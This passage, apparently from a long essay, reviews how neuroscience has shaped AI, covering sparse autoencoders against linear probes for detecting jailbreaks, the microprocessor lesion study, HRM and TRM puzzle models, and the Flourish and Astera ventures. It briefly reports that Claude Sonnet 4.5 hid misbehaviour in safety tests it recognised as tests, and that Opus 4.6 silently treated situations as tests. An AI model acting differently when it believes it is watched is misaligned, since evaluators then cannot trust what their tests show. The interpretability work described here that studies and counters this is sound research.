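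The researchers trained the detectors on some jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests) and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat it in capital letters. The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A detector based on one autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. A detector based on about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

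Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what this showed. He expected that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe here. He thought interpretability is most useful where nobody can collect examples that isolate the concept. For example, it may be hard to find data that separates a model's own view of the right answer from its guess at what the user thinks is right. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that his doubts came from several failed applications, not only this test.

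Marks is right that a comparison with a good set of labelled examples favours the probe. But another of the team's results counts against the autoencoders themselves. When the team trained a linear probe on the activity as rebuilt by the autoencoder, instead of the original activity, the probe also did worse on new prompts, so the autoencoder had lost information that the model contained.

The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its data. The harmful and harmless prompts had come from different collections, and small formatting differences, such as brackets at the end, revealed which prompts were harmful. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results on this kind of task with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

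Korznikov and colleagues ran the same kind of check as Olshausen and Field had in 1996. They made artificial activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four leading autoencoder designs on it. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variation, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. They had found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since dangerous behaviour may be rare.

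The same group then used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions that kept part of the network at or near its random starting values.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

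These results show that a high score on the usual tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. They don't prove that the ordinary features are meaningless. In one version, each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start (1 means the same direction), which leaves room for a learned component of up to 0.6.

### How the laboratories changed course

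Smith and colleagues announced that they would make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but keep using them as a tool. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, called them "pretty great" for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. He said simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

His main example came from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour because the model recognised them as tests. Using a method that needed no autoencoder, researchers recorded the model's internal activity on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted one from the other. Removing that difference from the model's activity during the tests made it act less as if it were being tested, so the tests became informative again.

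Anthropic moved more slowly. In June 2026 its *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described sparse autoencoders as "a valuable tool". In December Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the past year from a long-term effort to break models down into understandable components to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it.

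Some newer tools keep the reconstruction part of the sparse coding objective but drop the sparsity part. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and another to rebuild the activity from the description. The written description replaces the sparse list of features. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped Anthropic find cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the team checked its findings with other methods. The design comes from machine learning and draws little on research into the visual cortex.

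### Single units, deletions and comparisons

Hubel and Wiesel's approach of looking for whatever makes a cell fire also works on artificial units. In 2021 OpenAI found a unit in its image model CLIP that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". The researchers compared it to cells in epilepsy patients that respond to both pictures of a famous person and the person's name.

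Other researchers have returned to single units as an alternative to sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose units in language models partly by the passages that activated them most. These units usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods and required no training.

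A second borrowed method is the lesion study, in which researchers remove a part and see what fails, as doctors did unintentionally with H.M. In 2018 a DeepMind team deleted units from image networks. Units with an obvious preference, such as for cats, were no more important to the network's accuracy than units whose preferences were hard to interpret, so a unit that is easy to name may matter little.

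AI researchers also use similarity matrices to compare one network with another, though a close match is weak evidence about mechanism here too.

### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried common neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, as it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had a full wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and an exact record of when each switched on.

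"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed transistors from a simulated chip one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A few transistors were essential to only one game, but they carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that any program might use. A researcher who saw only the removal results might wrongly conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

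Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, though they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity across regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. Another analysis did correctly identify the chip's clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory. But none of these results would have led anyone to discover that the chip fetches instructions, decodes them and carries them out in turn.

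Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a microprocessor to a brain, but the comparison with AI models is uncomfortable. Interpretability researchers often point out that, unlike neuroscientists, they can record every unit and delete any of them. Jonas and Kording could do the same with their chip, but that wasn't enough to understand how it worked.

They blamed part of the problem on the narrow range of behaviour they had studied, and a similar objection has come up with language models. In November 2026 the company Goodfire argued that single units in these models are already fairly easy to interpret. It reported that removing the weakest 92% of unit activity raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replied that the result depends on which texts Goodfire used. The post's pseudonymous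 writer asked for the same tests on jailbreaks, nonsense and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This is a fair request, because unexpected behaviour on unusual inputs is a large part of what safety researchers want to explain.

The best protection against a wrong explanation is to test what it predicts. Someone who believed in a Donkey Kong transistor could have checked whether a fourth game still ran without it. DeepMind tested detectors of harmful intent on new jailbreaks, and the linear probe succeeded while the autoencoder features failed.

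### The NeuroAI for AI Safety roadmap

In a 2024 roadmap for neuroscientists and funders of AI safety, Mineault and colleagues collected the wider set of ideas for using neuroscience to make AI safer. They sorted the proposals using a DeepMind scheme based on three properties: robustness (the system copes safely with unexpected inputs), specification (it pursues what people intended, not just what they literally asked for) and assurance (people can check what it is doing). They labelled some proposals "simulation" because a copy of a human mind might have all three properties.

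| Proposal | Aim |
|---|---|
| Model the senses in detail and copy what makes them reliable | Robustness |
| Train AI on brain data | Specification, robustness |
| Work out what the brain's own reward signals are | Specification |
| Train AI through stages modelled on evolution | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Assurance |
| Scale up existing models of human reasoning | Simulation, assurance |
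| Simulate a brain and body from recordings of activity and behaviour | Simulation |
| Simulate a brain in detail from its wiring and activity | Simulation |

Mineault and colleagues prefer approaches that improve safety without drastically raising capabilities. Interpretability meets this condition most easily. Robustness is harder to separate from capability, because a robot that copes with unfamiliar surroundings is both safer and more useful. The same is true of a working simulation of human thought.

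People are not especially safe, since they fight wars and favour their own group. Mineault and colleagues accept this objection and recommend copying only selected properties, such as reliable perception and the capacity to cooperate. That requires knowing which parts of the brain produce those properties, and they concede that it is very hard to predict which details matter.

Researchers have since made uneven progress on the list. Training on brain recordings has brought modest gains in small models. The 2025 model of the mouse visual cortex is the kind of sensory model the roadmap called for, but no leading developer is known to have built its properties into an AI system. The 2026 fly connectome supplies wiring for a simulation, but a fly's mind is of little use as a model for safe AI. The search for the brain's reward signals, which overlaps with AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's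 proposal to study innate drives, remains mostly theoretical. Interpretability has advanced furthest, and AI companies now use it to check models before release and to investigate misbehaviour afterwards.

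## Searching the brain for new AI designs

Some AI developers study the brain to find better AI designs. Any brain research they pay for is an intended transfer rather than a spillover, but their results still help show how much AI can gain from studying brains.

The brain-inspired design with the most test results so far is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small artificial network that solves puzzles. Wang, Li and colleagues introduced it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (June 2025). Most of them worked at Sapient Intelligence, an AI company in Singapore. They took their ideas from published neuroscience and did no brain experiments of their own.

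### A fast module and a slow module

HRM's developers cited three findings about the brain:

- The cortex is a hierarchy. Lower areas deal with the immediate details of sensation and movement, and higher areas combine information over longer periods.
- The levels work at different speeds. Brain waves include slow rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles a second and fast ones of 30 to 100.
- Signals travel in loops between areas, so the brain can refine a first impression.

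HRM has a fast module for details and a slow module for the overall plan. Each is a transformer with four layers, and each keeps a set of numbers called its state. One pass through the model works like this:

1. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle, its own state and the slow module's state.
2. The slow module updates its state once, using the fast module's result.
3. Both modules repeat these steps.
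4. An output layer turns the slow module's state into an answer.

The model can then start another pass from the states it has reached, for up to 16 passes in all. This repetition is the refinement loop. During training, the program corrects the weights after every pass. Each pass contains six updates, and each update uses four layers, so 16 passes send a puzzle through 6 × 4 × 16 = 384 layers, although the model has only eight.

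Ordinary backpropagation would work back through every update in a pass and need memory for all of them. HRM works back through only the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues argued that this saves memory and is more like the brain, which is unlikely to store its recent activity and run through it in reverse.

### Size and scores

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives two or three examples of a grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version from 2025.

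HRM scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with 27 million weights and about 1,000 training tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini, a much larger language model, scored 34.5%. The table also includes a later model, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), and an ordinary transformer that makes a single pass.

| Model | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass transformer | 27 million | 21.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
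| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% | 74.7% | 85.3% |

A system built around xAI's Grok 4 scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 later in 2025, reaching 79.6%. HRM's developers described its Sudoku results as nearly perfect, but that was for a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles. The 55% in the table is for a version trained on 1,000.

The figure of 27 million weights also leaves out the labels that HRM learns for ARC-AGI puzzles. It learns a separate label of 512 numbers for each version of each puzzle, including rotated and recoloured copies. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues counted about 449 million numbers in these labels in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). With the labels included, HRM has 476 million adjustable numbers and TRM has 456 million, so the two models are much closer in size than they appear in the table.

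### Which parts produced the score?

In August 2025, the ARC Prize team, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles that HRM's developers had not seen. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which the team called impressive for such a small model, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which the team did not consider meaningful progress.

The team then changed one part of the system at a time:

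- It replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. The score fell by about 5 percentage points at most. With a single pass, there was no difference.
- It varied the number of passes. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it.
- It trained a model with up to 16 passes but allowed it only one when solving the test puzzles. This model beat one trained with a single pass by more than 15 points, so the loop mainly improves what the network learns.
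- It removed 560 of the 960 training tasks and kept only the examples from the puzzles in the test. The score fell from 41% to 31%, so most of HRM's ability came from studying those particular puzzles.

HRM also does more computation than a transformer of the same size, which may explain part of its small advantage. The fast and slow modules therefore contributed little to the ARC score, and the refinement loop contributed a great deal.

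Brain researchers at MIT reached a similar conclusion with Sudoku. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module and gave the fast one eight layers instead of four. The new version did as well as the original or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They also pointed out that HRM's training closely resembles that of a diffusion model, which doesn't work back through all the earlier steps either. Machine learning developers had therefore already found a similar shortcut without relying on the brain.

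### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), from a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, simplified HRM and got better results. Its Tiny Recursive Model replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network. The paper won first prize for papers in the 2025 ARC competition (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

She also gave a simpler explanation for the two states, one that doesn't rely on anything about the brain. In her account, the slow module's state holds the model's current answer, and the fast module's state holds its intermediate reasoning. A model that keeps only the answer loses the reasoning that led to it, and a model with a single state has to fit both into the same space.

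Her experiments on Sudoku support this explanation. The full model in these experiments is a variant without attention layers, which suits small grids.

| Version of TRM | Sudoku puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Full model | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| HRM's shortened backpropagation | 56.5% |

The result in the last row fits the brain analogy least well. HRM's developers had defended the shortened backpropagation partly because it was more like the brain, but it was the most harmful feature she tested. TRM instead backpropagates through every update in the last part of each pass. This takes more memory, but the network is small enough to allow it.

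*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that these models need more computation than their small number of weights would lead one to expect, because they use the same weights many times for each answer. On ARC-AGI they also solve up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and take the most common answers.

### How much of this came from the brain?

The refinement loop resembles the loops between brain areas, the third finding that HRM's developers cited, but AI researchers already had it. The Universal Transformer of 2018 applied the same layers repeatedly and learned when to stop. An earlier design, the Clockwork RNN, had modules that updated at different speeds. The brain findings gave Wang and colleagues a reason to combine such ideas, and Jolicoeur-Martineau then simplified their model. Even without those findings, someone would probably have built a model like TRM within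 a year or two.

Wang and colleagues offered another kind of evidence, a comparison with the mouse cortex. They used the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a set of activity varies in:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If four directions vary equally, with λ = 1, the ratio is 16/4 = 4. If one has a λ of 9 and the others stay at 1, the ratio is 144/84, or about 1.7. In mice, the ratio is about 2.25 times as high in the higher areas of the cortex as in the lower ones. After HRM was trained on Sudoku, the ratio was 90 in its slow module, 3 times the 30 in its fast one. Before training, it was about 41 in both.

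The developers called this evidence correlational. If Jolicoeur-Martineau is right that the slow module's state holds the answer, the evidence also has a more mundane explanation, because answers differ in many ways from one puzzle to the next.

Later tests also cast doubt on the idea of a slow planner and a fast worker. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) interfered with each module while HRM solved puzzles. In Sudoku, the slow module held the developing solution, and freezing the fast module's state made almost no difference. In mazes, the fast module held the developing path. When they replaced its state with one from a different maze, about half of the valid paths disappeared, whereas replacing the slow module's state had little effect until the end. They also found that transformers with a loop but only one state did about as well as HRM on Sudoku,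 while networks without a refinement loop did much worse.

### The same design in a language model

These tests used small puzzles, and the two modules may matter more on other tasks. In May 2026 HRM's developers published a language model with 1 billion weights, described in *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They trained it on 40 billion unique tokens for about $1,500. It scored about as well as some open models with 2 to 7 billion weights that had taken roughly 100 to 400 times as much computation to train.

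That comparison favours the design. The other models learned mostly from ordinary text, while HRM-Text learned only from questions and answers, the same format as the tests. Larger AI models had written some of those answers, and the $1,500 does not include the cost of training them. A better comparison starts with an ordinary transformer and adds one change at a time, using the same amount of training computation for each version.

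| Version | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Train only on predicting the answers | 47.7% | 69.8% |
| Let every word of a question draw on every other | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| Replace the transformer with HRM | 60.7% | 84.5% |

HRM's design produced 7.6 of the 20 points gained in general knowledge and 9.5 of the 36 gained in mathematics. Repeating layers explains some of this improvement, but perhaps not all. On a reading test called DROP, a transformer that only repeated its layers scored 76.2%, while HRM scored 82.2%.

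TRM did worse than HRM here. With 1 billion weights, its training became unstable. With 0.6 billion, it roughly matched HRM but used twice as much computation, because each TRM update uses the whole network while each HRM update uses only one of its two halves. So separate modules may be worth having in a language model because they save computation, a reason that has little to do with the brain.

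These results come from HRM's developers and need an independent test. Neri and colleagues added another level of fast and slow updates to HRM, TRM and a related model, and found no consistent benefit. But they had so little computing power that none of their models could solve more than a handful of puzzles, so their experiment can't show whether the extra level helps. HRM-Text has also moved away from one of its brain-inspired features by working back through up to five updates instead of two.

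### Flourish

HRM's developers started from published findings, whereas Flourish, a company in New York, plans to make its own discoveries. Its founders are Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier sold a brain-computer interface company to Meta, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. In June 2026 Flourish raised $500 million from Jeff Bezos and others, at a reported valuation of $2.5 billion.

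The company Flourish hypothesizes that the brain has a "core algorithm", and that a machine using it could learn continuously with far less data and power than today's AI. It wants to build Cortex AI, a system that runs on 50 watts or less. A single chip in an AI training cluster uses more than 30 times the brain's 20 watts, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*.

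Neuroscientists at Flourish will do laboratory experiments alongside its AI researchers. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reports that they will look for the algorithm in connectomes. The company also plans to sell the models it develops along the way. As of June 2026, it had not shown a working system. It is not known to have announced a plan for making its AI safe or a policy on publishing its discoveries, and investors who want a return have reason to keep a valuable algorithm secret.

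The power comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because a brain serves one person while AI chips serve many. If eight chips of 700 watts each answered 200 people at the same time, they would use 28 watts per person. The comparison of training data is more convincing. Reardon told Wired that a baby learns English from "a couple hundred thousand utterances". That is probably too low, since most estimates run to millions of words a year, but large language models train on trillions.

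### Is there a core algorithm?

The best argument for a core algorithm is that the cortex looks much the same everywhere. Most of it has six layers, with similar cell types and connections, whether the area deals with sight, touch or language. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all these areas do the same basic computation and differ mainly in where their signals come from and go to.

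Experiments on ferrets support him. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, much like the cells Hubel and Wiesel studied in cats, and the ferrets could use this area to detect light, although it was less orderly than a normal visual cortex.

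Other neuroscientists doubt that areas of the cortex are similar enough to support Mountcastle's theory. In 2005 Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed the evidence on cortical columns, the small repeated units in the theory, and called the column "a structure without a function". They noted that some kinds of column vary between species, and even between animals of the same species, with no obvious effect on what the animals can do. In 2014 Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued that the cortex probably uses a varied set of basic operations and combines them differently in different areas. In 2018 the Allen Institute found that a visual and a motor area in mice shared most types of inhibitory neuron but few types of excitatory neuron.

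The ferret experiments make it likely that different areas of the cortex learn in the same way, but Flourish needs more than that. A shared algorithm might be no better than backpropagation, and AI already has one design, the transformer, that handles text, images and sound. The cortex also relies on dopamine neurons and the hippocampus, so an algorithm for the cortex alone might not learn as people do.

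It may also be hard to recognise the algorithm in a wiring diagram. Decades after the first connectome, a worm's, was mapped, researchers still could not predict the worm's behaviour from the map alone. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of a computer chip, but it was not enough to explain how the chip worked. Flourish can at least test its ideas by building them, which many neuroscientists lack the money to do.

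### Astera

The cryptocurrency billionaire Jed McCaleb founded the Astera Institute, a nonprofit, in 2020 with the biologist Seemay Chou. It has two linked programmes. In December 2025 it committed more than $600 million over ten years to neuroscience under Doris Tsao, who is known for working out how neurons in monkeys represent faces. In February 2026 it committed more than $1 billion, also over ten years, to brain-inspired AI under Dileep George, who came from Google DeepMind.

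Tsao's hypothesis is more specific than Flourish's. Astera Institute's *Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program* (2025) describes a program based on the hypothesis that the brain represents the world with basic units and rules for combining them, much as a language has words and grammar. The team will first record from many neurons at once during a wide range of experiences and actions, then try to write new combinations of these units into the brain. For example, if researchers thought they had found the patterns for "apple" and "on the left", they could write both into an animal's brain and see whether the animal reached left for food.

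This is a stronger test than recording alone, because a wrong theory should produce the wrong behaviour. The plan is to start with mice that run through mazes with tiny brain implants, then move on to monkeys and people, according to a Forbes article reproduced in QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026).

The neuroscience programme is only partly intended to inform AI. Astera Institute's *Neuro* also lists explaining consciousness and developing new treatments for blindness, depression and other conditions among its aims.

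George's group starts from the view that transformers, however large, lack some abilities that brains have. The announcement, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026), lists long-range planning, continuous learning, learning from a few examples and coping with unfamiliar situations. The claim about planning is already less true than it was, since by late 2026 AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Forbes that he expects general AI to need many medium-sized breakthroughs, not one big idea.

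George has had some success with this approach before. In 2017 his company Vicarious published a vision system, based partly on the visual cortex, that could read the distorted letters websites use to block automated programs. It needed far fewer training examples than conventional networks. But few other developers adopted it, and general image recognition kept improving through larger networks and more data.

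Astera promises to share its work openly. Its neuroscience programme will publish only outside traditional journals, and says it will release results, data, code and methods as they become available. According to Astera Institute's *Neuro-AI*, the AI teams do not have to publish their results, so outsiders may not learn of everything they find. If the teams find a much better design and publish it openly, every AI developer could use it, including the companies that Astera hopes to offer an alternative to.

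McCaleb presents the work as a route to safer AI. He told Forbes that if AI "works more like the human brain, there's a better chance we can understand it". HRM gives reason to doubt this, because it reasons in its internal states instead of in words, so people cannot read its steps as they can with many language models. Rodrigues and Kang used sparse autoencoders to look for the features behind its answers, but removing the 50 that seemed most important did no more damage than removing 50 at random. A system built on Tsao's units and rules might be easier to interpret, but only if the brain works that way and the AI uses the same units.

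Astera's pages on the two programmes describe questions and methods but list no results yet. The AI group plans to measure its progress on tasks that people do much better than the best AI. Ordinary models keep improving at such tasks, so the group will have to show that its designs solve them with less data or power, or before larger transformers do.

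## How much brain research has changed the timing of AI

Flourish and Astera expect brain research to supply something that AI developers would otherwise take many years to find. The eight cases show how often that has happened so far. The table gives the number of years between a brain finding and its first notable use in AI. Brain-like chips and the newest designs have no single starting date because they draw on findings that built up over decades.

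| Case | What passed to AI | Intended? | Years to use | Nearest independent route | In leading systems in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | Layout of convolutional networks | No | 27 (1962–1989) | Speech networks, 1987 | Partly, since transformers have replaced much of it |
| Animal learning | Temporal-difference (TD) learning | Partly | 16 (1972–1988) | Checkers program, 1959; automatic controller, 1977 | Reinforcement learning yes, TD errors unknown |
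| Memory and synapses | Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | No | 7 (2009–2016) | Similar penalty, 2002 | None known |
| Brain-tissue images | A test problem and labelled images | No | 4 (2011–2015) | Fully convolutional network, 2014 | U-Nets now rare in new image generators |
| Brain recordings | Training data | Partly | 3 at most (2016–2019) | Adversarial training; imitating other models | None known |
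| Brain-like chips | Spikes, memory beside processors | Mostly | Decades | Low-precision arithmetic on GPUs | None known |
| Looking inside models | Sparse coding | No | 25 (1996–2021) | Statistical technique, 1996 | Developers use it to inspect models, not to run them |
| New designs | Fast and slow modules | Partly | Decades | Universal Transformer, 2018 | None known |

Images and recordings from brain research reached AI within a few years, but most of the ideas took 16 to 27 years. Every case also had a rival route, which usually appeared within a few years of the brain-inspired one and sometimes before it.

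The most widely adopted methods came mainly from research with aims other than improving AI. Deliberate attempts to improve AI by studying brains have produced little that leading developers use, with the partial exception of the US Air Force project that led to TD learning. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of the deliberate attempts are less than 20 years old.

People also cite these cases as successes or fund them as promising, so they make brain research look more productive for AI than a random sample of projects would. On the other hand, the table leaves out brain research's biggest contribution to AI, the artificial neuron of 1943.

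### Does neuroscience drive AI?

Hassabis and colleagues argued in 2017 that there are far more possible designs for an intelligent machine than anyone could try, and that very few are likely to work. They reasoned that the brain is the only proof that any design works, so it makes sense to look there for ideas. They treated similarity to the brain as "a guide, not a strict requirement", and wanted AI developers to borrow its algorithms but ignore the details of its circuits. This set them apart from the Blue Brain Project and the designers of brain-like chips.

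Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, called neuroscience "an important driver of progress" in AI and concluded that faster progress requires investment in research that joins the two fields. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must match a real one at moving around and coping with its surroundings. The 27 authors include Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who helped create modern AI, so the view has some support within the field. But many of the others are neuroscientists, and they were calling for investment in their own kind of research.

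Samuel Gershman's sceptical reading of convolutional networks and TD learning is part of his broader argument that researchers can't discover a principle of computation just by looking at recordings of neurons, because they need a theory to know what to look for. In his account, neuroscientists have usually taken those theories from other fields. For example, information theory led to the idea that the senses compress their input, and the physics of magnets led to a theory of memory. He accepts that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but thinks that ideas mostly went the other way.

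Sparse coding is a problem for this account because it came to AI from a theory of the visual cortex, although statisticians had a similar method.

Gershman recommends using the brain as a check on algorithms that engineers have already invented. If neuroscientists then find signs of an algorithm in the brain, that suggests the engineers are on the right track. Hassabis and colleagues had made the same suggestion, so the two sides disagree mainly about the brain as a source of ideas. The check has been of limited use so far. Neuroscientists found TD errors in dopamine neurons after TD-Gammon had already shown that the method worked. The usual measures of similarity to the brain also give very different vision models about the same score, so developers can't use them to decide which model to build.

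Attention is the most important disputed example because it is the central operation of the transformer. Hassabis and colleagues pointed out that people look at a scene one part at a time, and that this inspired networks that take a series of "glimpses" of an image. They also linked attention to advances in machine translation. But Dzmitry Bahdanau, who devised the translation method in 2014, later recalled that he was trying to fix a bottleneck in his network. His idea came from school exercises in which his eyes moved back and forth between two languages, and it required no brain research. His co-author Bengio suggested the word "attention" near the end of the project.

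Estimates of neuroscience's influence on AI depend heavily on who makes them. A 2026 memo on whether scientists should try to copy a human brain in a computer lists 20 major advances in deep learning. An AI model wrote most of the appendix containing this list. The memo rates the influence of neuroscience as strong for two of the advances (the neural network itself and convolutional networks), weak for five, including attention, and absent for the other 13. Dropout is among the 13, but Hassabis and colleagues trace it to the random firing of neurons.

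Neuroscience and AI have clearly moved apart. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) describes this split in an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and was one of Zador's co-authors. The article suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience "may still unveil secrets for AI" in the long term.

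### What citation studies measure

Citations can be used to test these claims on thousands of papers at once, but the analysis has to distinguish AI papers that cite neuroscience from neuroscience papers that cite AI. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Renato Duarte describes an analysis of both directions. He found that what passes from AI to neuroscience is mostly tools, while much of what passes the other way is classical concepts. The connection is growing but narrow. He adds that recent AI systems owe neuroscience "surprisingly little" in how they work.

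This fits the eight cases, in which the brain findings behind the most widely used methods date from the 1960s and 1970s. But neuroscience has had more influence than Duarte's results suggest, according to two replies that The Transmitter also published. The reason given in one is that people carry ideas between fields without citing them. The reason given in the other is that the number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising, even if they are a small part of a huge field.

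The first reply is a fair criticism, because Hassabis and Kumaran brought their neuroscience training to DeepMind and a citation count would leave out most of what it contributed. Citations can also exaggerate influence, because researchers sometimes add a comparison with the brain after a method already works, as DeepMind's researchers did with experience replay.

Two other studies measure only how AI has spread within neuroscience, so they can't show how much brain research has contributed to AI. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2023) examined about 856,000 papers published in neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2019. Only 3% had an AI-related term in the title or abstract, though the share reached 10% by the end of the period. The researchers who wrote most of the AI papers tended to come from technical subjects,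 and the AI group became more isolated from other neuroscientists over time.

*A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025) mapped much the same papers by topic. AI was most closely tied to research on diseases such as Alzheimer's, and AI tools from one branch of neuroscience rarely spread to another. Both studies left out conference papers, which make up much of what AI researchers publish.

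Even if citations showed exactly who influenced whom, they couldn't show how long AI developers would have taken to find the same idea by themselves.

### Years brought forward

The effect of brain research on timing is a difference between two dates:

years brought forward = date without the transfer − date with it

The size of the effect depends on whether we date a method from its invention or from when it became useful. Brain research may have brought a method's invention forward by several years without making it useful any sooner.

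Convolutional networks, for example, read zip codes in 1989, and one won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Suppose that winning required a trained convolutional network, a large set of labelled photographs and fast graphics processors, and that the win came one year after the last of these was ready. Suppose also that the photographs and processors were both ready by 2011. The table gives three possible histories in which the recordings from cats' brains were never made. The chances are invented for illustration.

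| Year convolutional networks appear | Assumed chance | Delay to the method | Delay to the 2012 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 80% | 4 years | 0 years |
| 2005 | 15% | 16 years | 0 years |
| 2018 | 5% | 29 years | 7 years |
| Weighted average | | 7.05 years | 0.35 years |

On these assumptions, the recordings brought convolutional networks forward by about seven years on average, but the 2012 result by only about four months. That result depended on convolutional networks, but in most of these histories they would have been developed before the necessary hardware was available anyway. The whole four months comes from the unlikely history in which nobody finds the method for decades. Anyone who thinks brain research greatly accelerated AI has to believe that such long delays were fairly likely.

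The calculation could be wrong in either direction. If no one had invented convolutional networks by 2012, developers might have made progress with another method. But without the early cheque-reading systems, fewer people might have stayed in the field and been ready to use the new processors.

The time brain research saves also depends on how many groups are already looking for the same idea. Suppose each group has a 10% chance of finding it in any given year. One group takes 10 years on average, and two groups take 5.3 years. If the second group exists only because of brain research, that research saves 4.7 years. With five groups the average wait is 2.4 years, and a sixth cuts it to 2.1, a saving of about four months.

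Brain research probably affected AI's timing more in the past than it does now. Very few people were working on trial-and-error learning when Sutton and Barto began. Today thousands of well-funded researchers look for better designs, so any one source of inspiration is easier to replace.

The artificial neuron is the hardest case to judge. Statisticians and control engineers had much of the mathematics, and without brain research they might eventually have stacked simple adjustable functions in layers and trained them, though nobody knows when. Even a delay of ten or twenty years might not have mattered much by 2012, because computers were too slow for large networks until then. But many people worked on neural networks when they were unfashionable because they knew that brains are made of simple connected cells. If brain research greatly accelerated AI, it probably did so by giving these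 people a reason to keep going.

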